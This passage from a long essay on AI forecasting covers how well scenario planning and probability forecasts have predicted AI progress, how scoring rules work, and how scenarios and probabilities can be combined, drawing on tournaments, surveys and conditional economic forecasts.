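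| Forecasters | Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| | Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| | Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Alone, seeing the crowd's forecasts | None | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| | Scenario | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| | Probability | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| In teams | None | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| | Scenario | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
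| | Probability | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Both kinds of training helped, and probability training helped more. With the three ways of working weighted equally, scenario training cut the average score from 0.43 to 0.39 in the first week, when forecasters knew least, but made almost no difference after that. Probability training cut the first week's score to 0.37, and in the last week the score was still clearly better with it (0.24) than with no training (0.28).

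The gap between the two courses is uncertain. Mellers and colleagues calculated that, if the courses were equally good, a difference as large as the one they found across all the first year's questions would arise by chance about 3% of the time. A later analysis from the same project, which included only people who had forecast more than 30 questions, found almost no difference, with scenario training improving scores by 11% and probability training by 10%. The project combined the two courses in the second year, so later rounds could not show which was better.

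The questions were also very different from those that scenario planners usually consider. They stayed open for 102 days on average, and a typical one was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before January 2012. Forecasters had no strategy to choose. The scenario course was 45 minutes of online instruction, much of it advice about probabilities, whereas in a full scenario exercise colleagues may spend months writing and arguing over stories about their own organisation.

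Planners might add that they care less about average accuracy than about a few major surprises. One question asked whether government forces would be involved in a deadly confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20% and lowered their forecasts over the following weeks. In December, a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, about what a steady forecast of 15% would earn, and did slightly worse than untrained people working alone. A single event can't show that training fails on surprises, since events with a 15% chance should sometimes happen. But someone planning for AI may face only one or two important events, and a slightly better average over 85 questions would do little to make up for getting those wrong.

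### Did scenarios prepare Shell for 1973?

Scenario planning owes much of its reputation to Shell. In the usual story, Pierre Wack's team imagined a sharp rise in oil prices, so Shell was ready when prices soared in 1973. Phadnis and colleagues write that Shell's successful response to the crisis brought the method to other companies' attention. By 1981, 38% of the thousand largest American companies reported using it.

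Schoemaker and Phadnis now tell the story differently. One of Shell's scenarios did anticipate that oil prices would triple, but a small group of planners in London had developed the scenarios without involving enough of the company's leaders, who ignored them. Schoemaker and Phadnis say Shell's later scenarios had more influence but were perhaps less farsighted.

The two versions can both be true. Managers who did nothing about a scenario in 1972 might still have remembered it in 1973 and reacted faster than their rivals. To show this, someone would have to compare Shell's decisions during the crisis with those of similar oil companies, and rule out other reasons for any difference, such as where each company got its oil. The scenario's success as a prediction is also hard to judge, because it was one of several, and a team that describes enough futures will sometimes describe the right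 one. Schoemaker and Phadnis mention that Shell, like the Pentagon and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, failed to anticipate the fall of the Berlin Wall.

Comparing many companies would be better than studying one, but it may not show whether scenario planning helps. A 2001 study found that firms using scenario planning grew faster and were more profitable. Phadnis and colleagues point out that successful firms may be more likely to have the time and money for it.

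The claim that scenarios help people recognise change earlier also rests on cases like Shell's. Schoemaker and Phadnis describe an American military supply agency that regularly reviewed about 100 signs of change and noticed early that companies were slowing their adoption of radio tags for tracking goods. But the case doesn't show whether the agency would have missed the slowdown without scenarios. A proper test would have to follow two groups of managers, one with scenarios and one without, until something changed.

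### Nobody has tested it on two peaks

There is fairly good evidence that scenarios change people's minds, including those of experts making real decisions. There is much less evidence that scenarios make people's judgements more accurate, and most of it comes from a short course that also taught participants how to handle probabilities. Derbyshire and colleagues think that no experiment on scenario planning has combined a random sample of the people who normally use it with random assignment to groups, and that it may be unreasonable to expect one. A company can hardly assign its executives to two groups at random and keep the groups from talking to each other.

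None of these studies deals with a quantity whose outcomes are known to form two clusters. The 30 years that the freight experts considered are not over, and nobody checked whether the futures they considered had one peak or two. Most of the tournament's questions had yes-or-no answers, so nobody could mistakenly choose a middle outcome. Goodwin and colleagues gave each product a demand distribution with a single peak at its average.

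Their experiment would be easy to adapt to bimodal outcomes. Demand for each product could fall near either 75 or 175 units with equal probability, so the average would still be 125 but sales would almost never be close to it. Students would see a long record of past sales, with or without a scenario for each cluster, and spread 100 points over the possible levels of demand. If scenarios help, the students who read them should put fewer points near 125 and divide the rest about equally between the clusters. If they instead follow the most recent sales figure, as Goodwin's students did, they will put few points near 125 but be confident in the wrong cluster about half the time.

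## How far can probability forecasts about AI be trusted?

If two forecasters disagree about how likely a middling outcome is, anyone can score their probabilities once the outcome is known to see which of them was right, which isn't possible with scenarios.

### How scoring exposes a false middle

Suppose two forecasters predict growth in some future year. One gives low, middle and high growth probabilities of 45%, 10% and 45%, and the other gives them 20%, 60% and 20%. A forecaster's logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. The highest possible score is zero, which a forecaster gets only by giving that outcome a probability of 100%.

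| Forecast (low, middle, high) | Score if growth is low or high | Score if growth is in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| 45%, 10%, 45% | −0.80 | −2.30 |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | −1.61 | −0.51 |

The first forecaster does better on average if the true chance of middling growth is below about 31%.

Neither forecaster can expect to gain by reporting something they don't believe. If a forecaster believes the probabilities are pᵢ but reports qᵢ, the average loss is

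Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ),

which is never negative and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. Someone who believes 45%, 10% and 45% but reports the second forecast to look moderate lowers their expected score from −0.95 to −1.50. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. The Brier score is proper too.

The rule also penalizes forecasters who are too sure that middling growth won't happen. In the two-world example, growth near 8.5% had a chance of about one in 50 million. A forecaster who gave middling growth that chance, and split the rest equally between low and high growth, would score −17.7 if middling growth occurred. After one such miss, this forecaster would need about 146 correct answers to catch up with the first forecaster above.

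This works only if the question asks for probabilities. If it instead asked for a single growth figure and scored it by squared error, the best forecast in the two-world example would again be 8.5%.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose the first forecaster's probabilities are exactly right. On one question, the second forecaster still has a 10% chance of scoring better. After ten independent questions, the first will be ahead about 99% of the time.

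But questions about AI are often not independent. If growth in ten countries depends on whether the same AI systems can automate research, the ten answers will tend to be similar and will provide little more evidence than one. This is a particular problem when the possible outcomes form two clusters, because whatever separates the clusters will affect many questions at once.

Checking calibration takes many questions. If a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of 20 independent events, anywhere from 10 to 18 could easily happen. If another forecaster's "70%" events happen only half the time, the total would often fall in the same range. With 200 events, the expected totals would be 140 for the first forecaster and 100 for the second, and chance would rarely hide the difference.

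Small differences in skill are even harder to detect. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a Metaculus contest in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 94% of the time. The professionals' 20-point lead in the second quarter of 2025 was statistically significant.

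The best evidence that people can forecast well comes from the American intelligence tournament in which the Good Judgment Project tested its training. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers report in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the project's average Brier scores on more than 400 questions were 25% to 70% lower than those of its rivals, which included a prediction market for intelligence analysts with access to classified information. Most of the questions resolved within months, and the organisers chose events that they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening.

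Evidence about the accuracy of longer-range forecasts arrives slowly. In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a foundation, commissioned 111 questions about AI progress, some looking more than six years ahead. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found that 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. The strongest evidence about forecasting skill therefore concerns events up to about a year away, but a government planning for AI needs to look much further ahead.

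### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to connect short-term and long-term forecasts. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022, brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about risks up to 2100. The institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

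The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to award prizes, so for the distant questions it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will forecast. The idea is that the best way to predict a careful group's forecasts is to look for the right answer. But if the whole group shares a mistake, someone who predicts the mistake will score well.

By mid-2025, 38 of the nearer questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to what happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students:

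| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold-medal standard by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| *Average* | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Better language models caused all four of these results, so they were not independent. If they had been, their joint chance would have been about one in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and about one in 500 on the experts'. Because of the shared cause, the record is closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones, and it is weaker evidence of bad judgement than the table suggests.

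Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, so their errors about AI did not come from a general doubt about technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Raising every technology forecast because of the AI results would have made these forecasts worse.

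Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the evidence that the median beat the no-change rule was weak, and it didn't beat the trend rule.

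That is a modest achievement, and simple rules are least useful for predicting whether the world will be normal or transformative. If growth jumps from 2% to 15% in one of the next ten years and stays there, a no-change rule will be right in nine years and badly wrong in the year of the jump. A good average score over the decade would not show whether a forecaster could predict the jump.

The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants had different views about long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Participants' accuracy therefore gives little reason to favor either the worried or the unworried group's forecasts for 2100.

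### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Other forecasts of AI test scores had also been too low. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews an experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of test results between 2021 and 2023. Progress on the MATH benchmark fell far into the upper tail of the forecasters' distributions. By the second year, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but superforecasters still underestimated progress.

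Forecasters who follow AI closely have done better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 survey respondents, most of whom had some professional or academic experience of AI. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Measure | At time of forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
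|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
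| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the five test forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. The respondents did much worse on the effects of AI outside the laboratory. They expected about half the revenue that the companies achieved, and about three times as much public concern as there was. The revenue figure they started from was partly out of date, which explains some of the error. But many respondents assumed that revenue would triple at most, and Epoch AI calculates that tripling even an updated figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

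A finance ministry cares more about revenue and jobs than about test scores, and people who agree about next year's scores can disagree about what those scores mean for the economy. In the survey, people with shorter and longer timelines for human-level AI did about equally well, so a year's results gave little help in choosing between their longer-term views.

More recent results are similar. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts and Todd also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, a reader should have expected it in six to 18 months.

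The fastest published scenario also overestimated the pace of progress. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. By July, with more data, they thought it was closer to 75%. So far, the pace of AI progress has fallen between the published extremes, though nearer the fast end than most forecasters expected. The middle-ground heuristic hasn't done badly on this quantity, which has changed fairly smoothly, but it hasn't yet been tested in a period when progress stalls or takes off.

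### A proof that may not count in time

The biggest surprise of 2026 came in mathematics. At the start of the year, mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, recounts that OpenAI solved a second in September and that superforecasters then gave a 10% chance that another would be solved by the end of the year. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that, working with Claude, he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is also a Millennium problem. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several proof-checking programs.

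One such miss doesn't show that the superforecasters were badly calibrated, but it adds to a run of errors in the same direction.

An older forecast shows how much a question's wording matters. The LEAP panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland explains that the question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute agrees, which it does no sooner than two years after publication. Mayland therefore gave a 2% chance for 2027 but 40% for 2030. The panel's medians for 2030 were about 20%.

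The 2% forecast will probably earn an excellent score, because a proof from 2026 can't meet the two-year rule by 2027. Yet anyone who read it as a forecast of what AI would be able to do was badly misled. Scores on the 2030 question could also be misleading. The Clay institute took seven years to recognise the proof of the first Millennium problem, and a similar delay would mean that neither of the 2026 proofs counted until 2033. Forecasters who correctly predicted the proofs would then lose points because they misjudged how long the institute would take to recognise them.

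### Should governments use probabilities of catastrophe?

In the existential risk tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and a quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor see this spread as one sign that such numbers are guesses. They argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for AI existential risk.

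A car insurer can base forecasts on similar past events, but no past event resembles extinction caused by AI closely enough for a forecaster to do the same. The Industrial Revolution and the extinction of animals reveal little about whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine. Counting the harm that AI has already done wouldn't help much either. titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that this would probably give a very low probability, but it would describe today's AI rather than the future systems that worry people.

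A forecaster can also work from a reliable theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and know enough physics to estimate how often large ones occur. Nobody has an equivalent theory of how AI will develop and how governments will respond to it.

The remaining reason to trust a forecast is the forecaster's track record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about, but one never gives a figure below 1%, and so would rate a one-in-a-million disaster as 10,000 times more likely than it is. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million questions to be 95% sure of detecting the difference with the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that the overestimate is "simply empirically undetectable".

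This conclusion is too strong because the forecasters it compares answer different sets of questions, so luck with the questions outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, about a hundred thousand would be enough to tell them apart with the logarithmic score. One or two thousand would be enough if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. An even simpler check is to count how many of the forecast events happen. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent disasters and none happens, 1% was probably too high, because a true 1% risk would produce that result only about 5% of the time.

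Forecasts about losing control of advanced AI remain hard to test in practice because nobody can assemble hundreds of independent events that resemble it. But it is still possible to identify forecasters who exaggerate rare dangers in general.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring pushes uncertain forecasters towards the top of their range, because a forecast of zero gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score if the event happens. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million. The best forecast under either score is the mean, about 0.5%. That is far above one in a million, but it is the right number for calculating expected losses, so the scoring rule has not inflated it.

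Their worry about who makes the forecasts is more convincing. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear a catastrophe may be more likely to take up forecasting. If extinction forecasters share a bias, they can't discover it by checking their forecasts against a few results, as election forecasters could.

Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on the view that a government should be able to explain why it restricts people's freedom, and they think it can't do so by citing a probability without justifying it. They don't object to such forecasts as research, and they would accept policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

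One reply is that governments can't avoid judging how likely a catastrophe is. Calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, only a vaguer one. A reader of the essay asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could doubt every estimate and still be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. The same reader wanted policies that help whether the risk is high or negligible. The objection is a good one, because if nobody knows the probability, confident inaction is as hard to justify as confident restriction.

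A second reply is that probabilities can be useful even when an event has no close precedent. On Metaculus, the pooled probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion. But those forecasters could see troops gathering and would soon learn whether they were right. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe may also get warning signs, though they have no earlier cases from which to learn which signs matter.

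Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that anyone who used the estimates at all should prefer the superforecasters', because specialists had generally forecast worse. But in the institute's later check, the specialists were just as accurate overall and had given higher probabilities to what AI actually achieved. This removes the main reason for preferring the superforecasters' 0.38% to the specialists' 3%, though it doesn't show that 3% is right.

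Governments can also ask experts for more than a probability. Lohn's *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) agrees that there is little empirical evidence about catastrophic AI risk and recommends additional ways to describe what experts don't know. A 5% estimate from someone who would be astonished to learn that the true figure was 20% calls for a different response than one that could easily double next week.

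### Rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor worry that forecasters overestimate the probability of rare disasters. In *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, Wright and Goodwin worry more that planners will give such events a tiny probability or never think of them. In one study they cite, Scottish textile producers saw other Scottish firms as their main competitors even though foreign companies were the more serious threat.

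Wright and Goodwin distinguish between facing a wide range of outcomes and lacking trustworthy probabilities for them. If the probabilities are well calibrated, a planner can use decision theory however far apart the outcomes are. A ministry that knew it faced an even chance of 2% or 15% growth would have a difficult decision to make, but it could trust its probabilities. The more serious problem arises when nobody can produce calibrated probabilities or check whether they are calibrated. Forecasters usually face both difficulties with unique and rare events.

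Weather forecasters can become well calibrated because they make similar forecasts every day and soon learn whether they were right, but people forecasting an AI catastrophe get no such practice. Wright and Goodwin add that even better probabilities might not persuade people to act. They suggest that before the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines might have refused to pay for armoured cockpit doors even if someone had warned them, because the cost would have been immediate and nobody would have got credit for preventing an attack.

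### Taleb against the superforecasters

Fat-tailed losses are a further problem because the average depends on how bad the worst cases are. In 2022, Nassim Taleb and colleagues criticised point forecasts of such quantities and attacked forecasting tournaments in particular. Tetlock and colleagues quote them as calling superforecasting a "masquerade" that tried to estimate extreme risks "via sports-like 'tournaments'". Taleb's group wanted researchers to use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a set of data.

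Skill at forecasting yes-or-no questions doesn't guarantee skill at estimating total damage. Suppose losses follow a power law and the smallest loss is $1 million. The chance that a loss exceeds $10 million is 6.9% if the exponent is 1.16 and 8.9% if it is 1.05. Two forecasters who gave these two probabilities would get nearly the same Brier score, but the average loss is $7.2 million in the first case and $21 million in the second.

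Tetlock and colleagues reply that the tournaments had a different purpose, to help intelligence analysts answer questions about the near future. They use signal detection theory to argue that the choice between better forecasts and protection against disaster is a false dichotomy. A warning system can catch more real threats by sounding the alarm more readily, but it will also raise more false alarms. Taleb and colleagues want society to accept more false alarms to miss fewer disasters. Better forecasting reduces the number of false alarms for any given share of threats caught.

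In their illustration, superforecasters who catch half of all real threats raise false alarms in 16% of harmless cases, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters. To catch 99% of threats, superforecasters must accept false alarms in 90% of harmless cases, and ordinary forecasters in 96%. The gap between the two groups therefore shrinks from 15 percentage points to 6 when forecasters must catch almost every threat.

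How far an alarm can be trusted also depends on how rare real threats are. If one suspected threat in a hundred is real, about 3% of the superforecasters' alarms will be justified when they catch half the threats, compared with 1.6% for the ordinary forecasters. The superforecasters' alarms are nearly twice as likely to be right, but 97% of them are still false. These curves also describe fairly common events, and Tetlock and colleagues admit that the benefit of their methods should shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and that nobody knows how quickly.

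Tetlock and colleagues argue persuasively in reply that anyone can invent a story in which a new technology destroys the world, so people who favour precaution need some way to dismiss the frivolous ones. Taleb and colleagues limit their advice to systemic risks with fat tails, but somebody still has to judge whether a particular threat belongs in that class and how plausible it is. Tetlock and colleagues think such judgements contain hidden probabilities, which it would be better to state and try to improve.

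Both sides are right about different questions. A good forecaster may be able to help with the yes-or-no question of whether an AI-enabled attack will shut down a power grid next year. But the total damage from AI-enabled attacks over the next thirty years may depend mostly on one event that has never happened, and a forecaster's tournament record is a poor reason to trust their single figure for it.

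### Which AI questions forecasters can answer

Forecasters deserve most trust on AI questions that resolve within about a year, are clearly defined and extend a trend that people already measure. A finance ministry could reasonably use pooled forecasts of next year's AI test scores, if it allows for forecasters having usually underestimated how fast scores rise. It should allow a much wider range for revenue, jobs and public opinion.

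There is less evidence for questions three to eight years ahead, but more will come in 2030, when another group of questions from the existential risk tournament resolves. One is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%. The answer depends on one philosopher's opinion, so it will be weaker evidence about AI than the answers to the questions about research spending and employment in the same group.

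AI is also making forecasts cheaper. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. A ministry could therefore ask hundreds of short-term questions about AI instead of a handful and learn sooner which methods work, though it would still have to wait until 2045 to check a forecast of growth in that year.

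Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the skills that researchers still need to test in AI forecasters. Policymakers need these forecasts most, because a general probability of catastrophe doesn't show how much a particular law would reduce the risk. Conditional forecasts are also hard to score, since if a government passes the law, nobody learns what would have happened without it.

Forecasters also cannot yet show whether long-run growth outcomes fall into two clusters. The world will follow only one path, and growth of either 2% or 15% would fit both a two-peaked forecast and a very wide single-peaked one. Scores on shorter-term questions can still show which forecasters are overconfident about middle outcomes, provided the questions include a middle answer.

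Even waiting until 2100 would hardly help us judge forecasts of extinction, because they can be scored only if humanity survives. In that case, the median expert's 3% will get a logarithmic score of −0.030 and the median superforecaster's 0.38% will get −0.004. That difference is about a thirtieth of the gap between the two growth forecasters when an extreme occurred.

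## How can scenarios and probabilities be used together?

Forecasters do best on questions that resolve within about a year, while most AI scenarios describe a world several years or decades away. A planner can connect forecasts to scenarios by finding short-term questions whose answers would probably differ between scenarios.

### Short questions about distant futures

Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, argue that scenarios give a government too many futures to act on, while forecasts answer narrower questions than the ones it needs answered. Scenario planners can describe China's rise, its collapse and everything in between. Forecasters can estimate the chance that a skirmish in the South China Sea will kill at least two Americans by the end of the year, but the government wants to know how far China will threaten its interests over decades.

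One method starts with a set of scenarios, and analysts then write a cluster of questions that will resolve soon and whose answers would point towards one scenario or another. Each question has to pass the "clairvoyance test": someone who could see the future must be able to answer it without asking what it means. "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes, but "Will I fall in love?" is too vague. Forecasters put probabilities on the answers, and analysts watch whether those probabilities move together.

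The article's example uses four scenarios that RAND wrote for China in 2050, ranging from "Triumphant China" to "Imploding China". Signs of triumph might include Chinese control of a disputed island by the end of 2020, economic growth above 10% in 2023, and a Chinese television network overtaking Voice of America among African viewers. The growth question is less useful because such fast growth was unlikely in 2023 even for a China on its way to triumph, so a "no" would hardly help anyone tell the four scenarios apart. A lower threshold would probably have separated them better.

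American intelligence agencies have watched for signs of attack, such as large troop movements, since the early 1960s. Scoblic and Tetlock add forecasts of these signs, so that planners can react before one appears. In the autumn of 2020, for example, forecasters gave a 68% chance that a COVID-19 vaccine would be widely available by the end of March 2021. Axios' *A new science of prediction* explains how a company could use such a figure to choose between a scenario in which life soon returned to normal and one in which the pandemic dragged on.

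### Objections from both sides

Scenario planners' distrust of probabilities is an obstacle to using the two together. Ramirez, Lang and Peterson (2021) list using probabilities as a mistake in their tongue-in-cheek guide, *Seven Sure-fire Ways to Do Scenario Planning Badly*, because they think probabilities cannot apply under radical uncertainty.

A subtler objection is that a probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde, in *Borrowing from Keynes’ A Treatise on Probability*, retell a story about a woman invited to bet on two tennis matches. The first is between players she has watched many times, and the second is between strangers. She gives each player a 50% chance in both matches, but she might bet only on the first. Someone who gives the transformative world a 50% chance is surely closer to her position in the second match. Derbyshire and his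 co-authors propose that planners rank uncertainties by the amount of evidence available. Planners could do that and still use probabilities, as long as they keep the two judgements separate.

Some forecasting specialists had doubts too. In 2021 the journal *Foresight* published the proposal with six commentaries, several of them sceptical that it could work under deep uncertainty. Fildes, who wrote one of the six, recalls in *Scenarios, strategic conversations, and forecasting* that the commentators considered the skill of superforecasters real but too small to make the proposal work. Fildes sees more promise in using forecasters to check whether a scenario still fits the facts as they develop, but also thinks scenario planners need forecasts even if they don't want them, because every plausible story contains trends and events with their own probabilities.

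Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) replied to the commentaries in *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, maintaining that the two methods work best together. Their design avoids part of the objection because forecasters assign probabilities to near-term events, not to the whole "Triumphant China" scenario. However, a planner who treats control of an island as a sign of that scenario must believe that such control is more likely in it than in the others. That is a judgement about probability even if nobody writes it down, and writing it down at least lets other people dispute it.

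### The five steps of Integrated Strategic Forecasting

In 2026 RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus published Integrated Strategic Forecasting, an exploratory method for using scenarios and probabilities together. One example starts with the question of how AI will change now that companies have released agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) as desktop products.

First, the team agrees on the topic, the time span and who will use the results. Second, it writes scenarios and breaks each one down into drivers of change, then smaller drivers, and finally observable signals. In an invented example for the desktop agents, a driver might be how far businesses trust them, and a signal might be large firms letting agents spend money without approval. The team turns the signals into questions with definite answers and keeps the ones with a high value of information, meaning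 their answers would be most likely to change its view.

In the third step, the team draws a map that groups the questions by signal and driver, to show which part of a scenario each forecast concerns. In the fourth, it feeds the forecasters' probabilities and reasons back into the scenarios, and reconsiders its assumptions when a question resolves unexpectedly. In the fifth, it briefs policymakers at a time that suits their planning cycle, then starts the process again.

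Earlier projects had tried parts of this. In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, held a two-day workshop for about 20 forecasters and specialists. The participants ranked the developments that might lead to each of four scenarios for 2030, and made forecasts about the most important developments. Their median estimate of the chance that more than ten organisations would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 was 51% under one policy on computer hardware and 68% under another. A difference like that is more useful to a government than either figure alone. However, only five or six people answered a typical question, and Metaculus warned readers not to treat the forecasts as authoritative.

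CSET's *Future Indices* describes a simplified version of question clusters on Foretell, a forecasting site at Georgetown University. Foretell's successor, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, carried out the work on Integrated Strategic Forecasting. The initiative has now closed, after publishing 409 questions and collecting about 200,000 forecasts. Its closure is a practical problem for the fifth step, because somebody has to keep asking the questions for years for the answers to show which scenario is emerging.

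### Growth in slow, moderate and rapid worlds

The largest set of conditional forecasts about AI and the economy comes from the Forecasting Research Institute and its academic partners. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants first divided their probability among slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, as in the institute's LEAP surveys. They then forecast US economic statistics, both overall and under each scenario.

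On average, the economists gave slow progress 38.6%, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. Even in the rapid scenario, where robots can work in any home or factory, the economists expected growth to be nowhere near 15%:

| Median forecast of annual US growth | Overall, 2045–2049 | Rapid scenario, 2025–2029 | Rapid scenario, 2045–2049 | 80% range, rapid scenario, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
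| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* gives the economists' growth forecasts for the other two scenarios in the later period as 2.0% with slow progress and 2.8% with moderate progress. Weighting the three forecasts by the scenarios' probabilities gives 2.6%, close to the economists' overall forecast of 2.5%. Medians don't have to average out like this, but a large gap would have suggested that the economists had different futures in mind when answering the two questions.

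These forecasts are evidence against a two-peaked distribution of growth. Forecast growth in the slow and rapid scenarios differs by only 1.5 percentage points, while the economists' range for the rapid scenario alone is six points wide. If growth in the other scenarios is similarly uncertain, the combined distribution has a single peak. Although the three scenarios describe very different technology, someone who saw 3% growth could hardly tell which of them had happened.

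The medians leave out some large disagreements. The 7.0% at the top of the economists' range is the median of their individual 90th percentiles. When Karger and colleagues instead averaged the economists' whole distributions, the 90th percentile rose to 8.4%. For the AI experts it reached 10%, the cap the researchers had set on the distributions, and some of these experts forecast growth well above that. The experts' differing views on the economic effects of very capable AI explained more of their disagreement about long-run outcomes than their differing views on how fast AI would improve.

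Other statistics differed more between the worlds. The economists expected the share of adults working or looking for work, about 62% when the study appeared, to fall by 2050 to 59.2% with slow progress and 55.0% with rapid progress, a difference of roughly 10 million people. They also expected the richest tenth of households to hold 80% of wealth in the rapid world, compared with 71% in 2023. Karger and colleagues warn that the slow and rapid worlds probably differ in other ways too, so the difference between them is not a clean estimate of AI's effect, and a law that slowed AI down would not necessarily keep those 10 million people in the workforce.

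The survey closed before much of the evidence appeared that AI progress was accelerating, so the 14% probability it gave rapid progress may be out of date. The forecasts within each scenario should stay useful for longer. A reader who now gives slow, moderate and rapid progress probabilities of 10%, 40% and 50% can keep the economists' growth rates and change only the weights, which raises average growth to about 3.1%. To expect much higher growth, that reader would also have to raise the growth rate in the rapid scenario.

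### First the world, then the outcome

Murray, who objected to averaging growth forecasts of 2% and 15%, also proposes that forecasters first estimate the probability that we are in each possible world, and then forecast separately what will happen in each. Nobody then has to report 8% growth unless they expect it.

Forecasters need to define each world before they can forecast it. If "transformative" means growth of about 15%, the definition already settles most of the forecast of growth within that world. If it means AI that can do nearly all human work, growth within that world is still very uncertain, as the economists' answers show. The second definition is more useful to a finance ministry, which can observe AI's capabilities long before it knows how fast the economy will grow in the 2040s.

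Here is an invented example with three worlds. Suppose a ministry wants to know the chance of some serious harm from AI, and writes W₁, W₂ and W₃ for slow, moderate and rapid progress. The overall chance is

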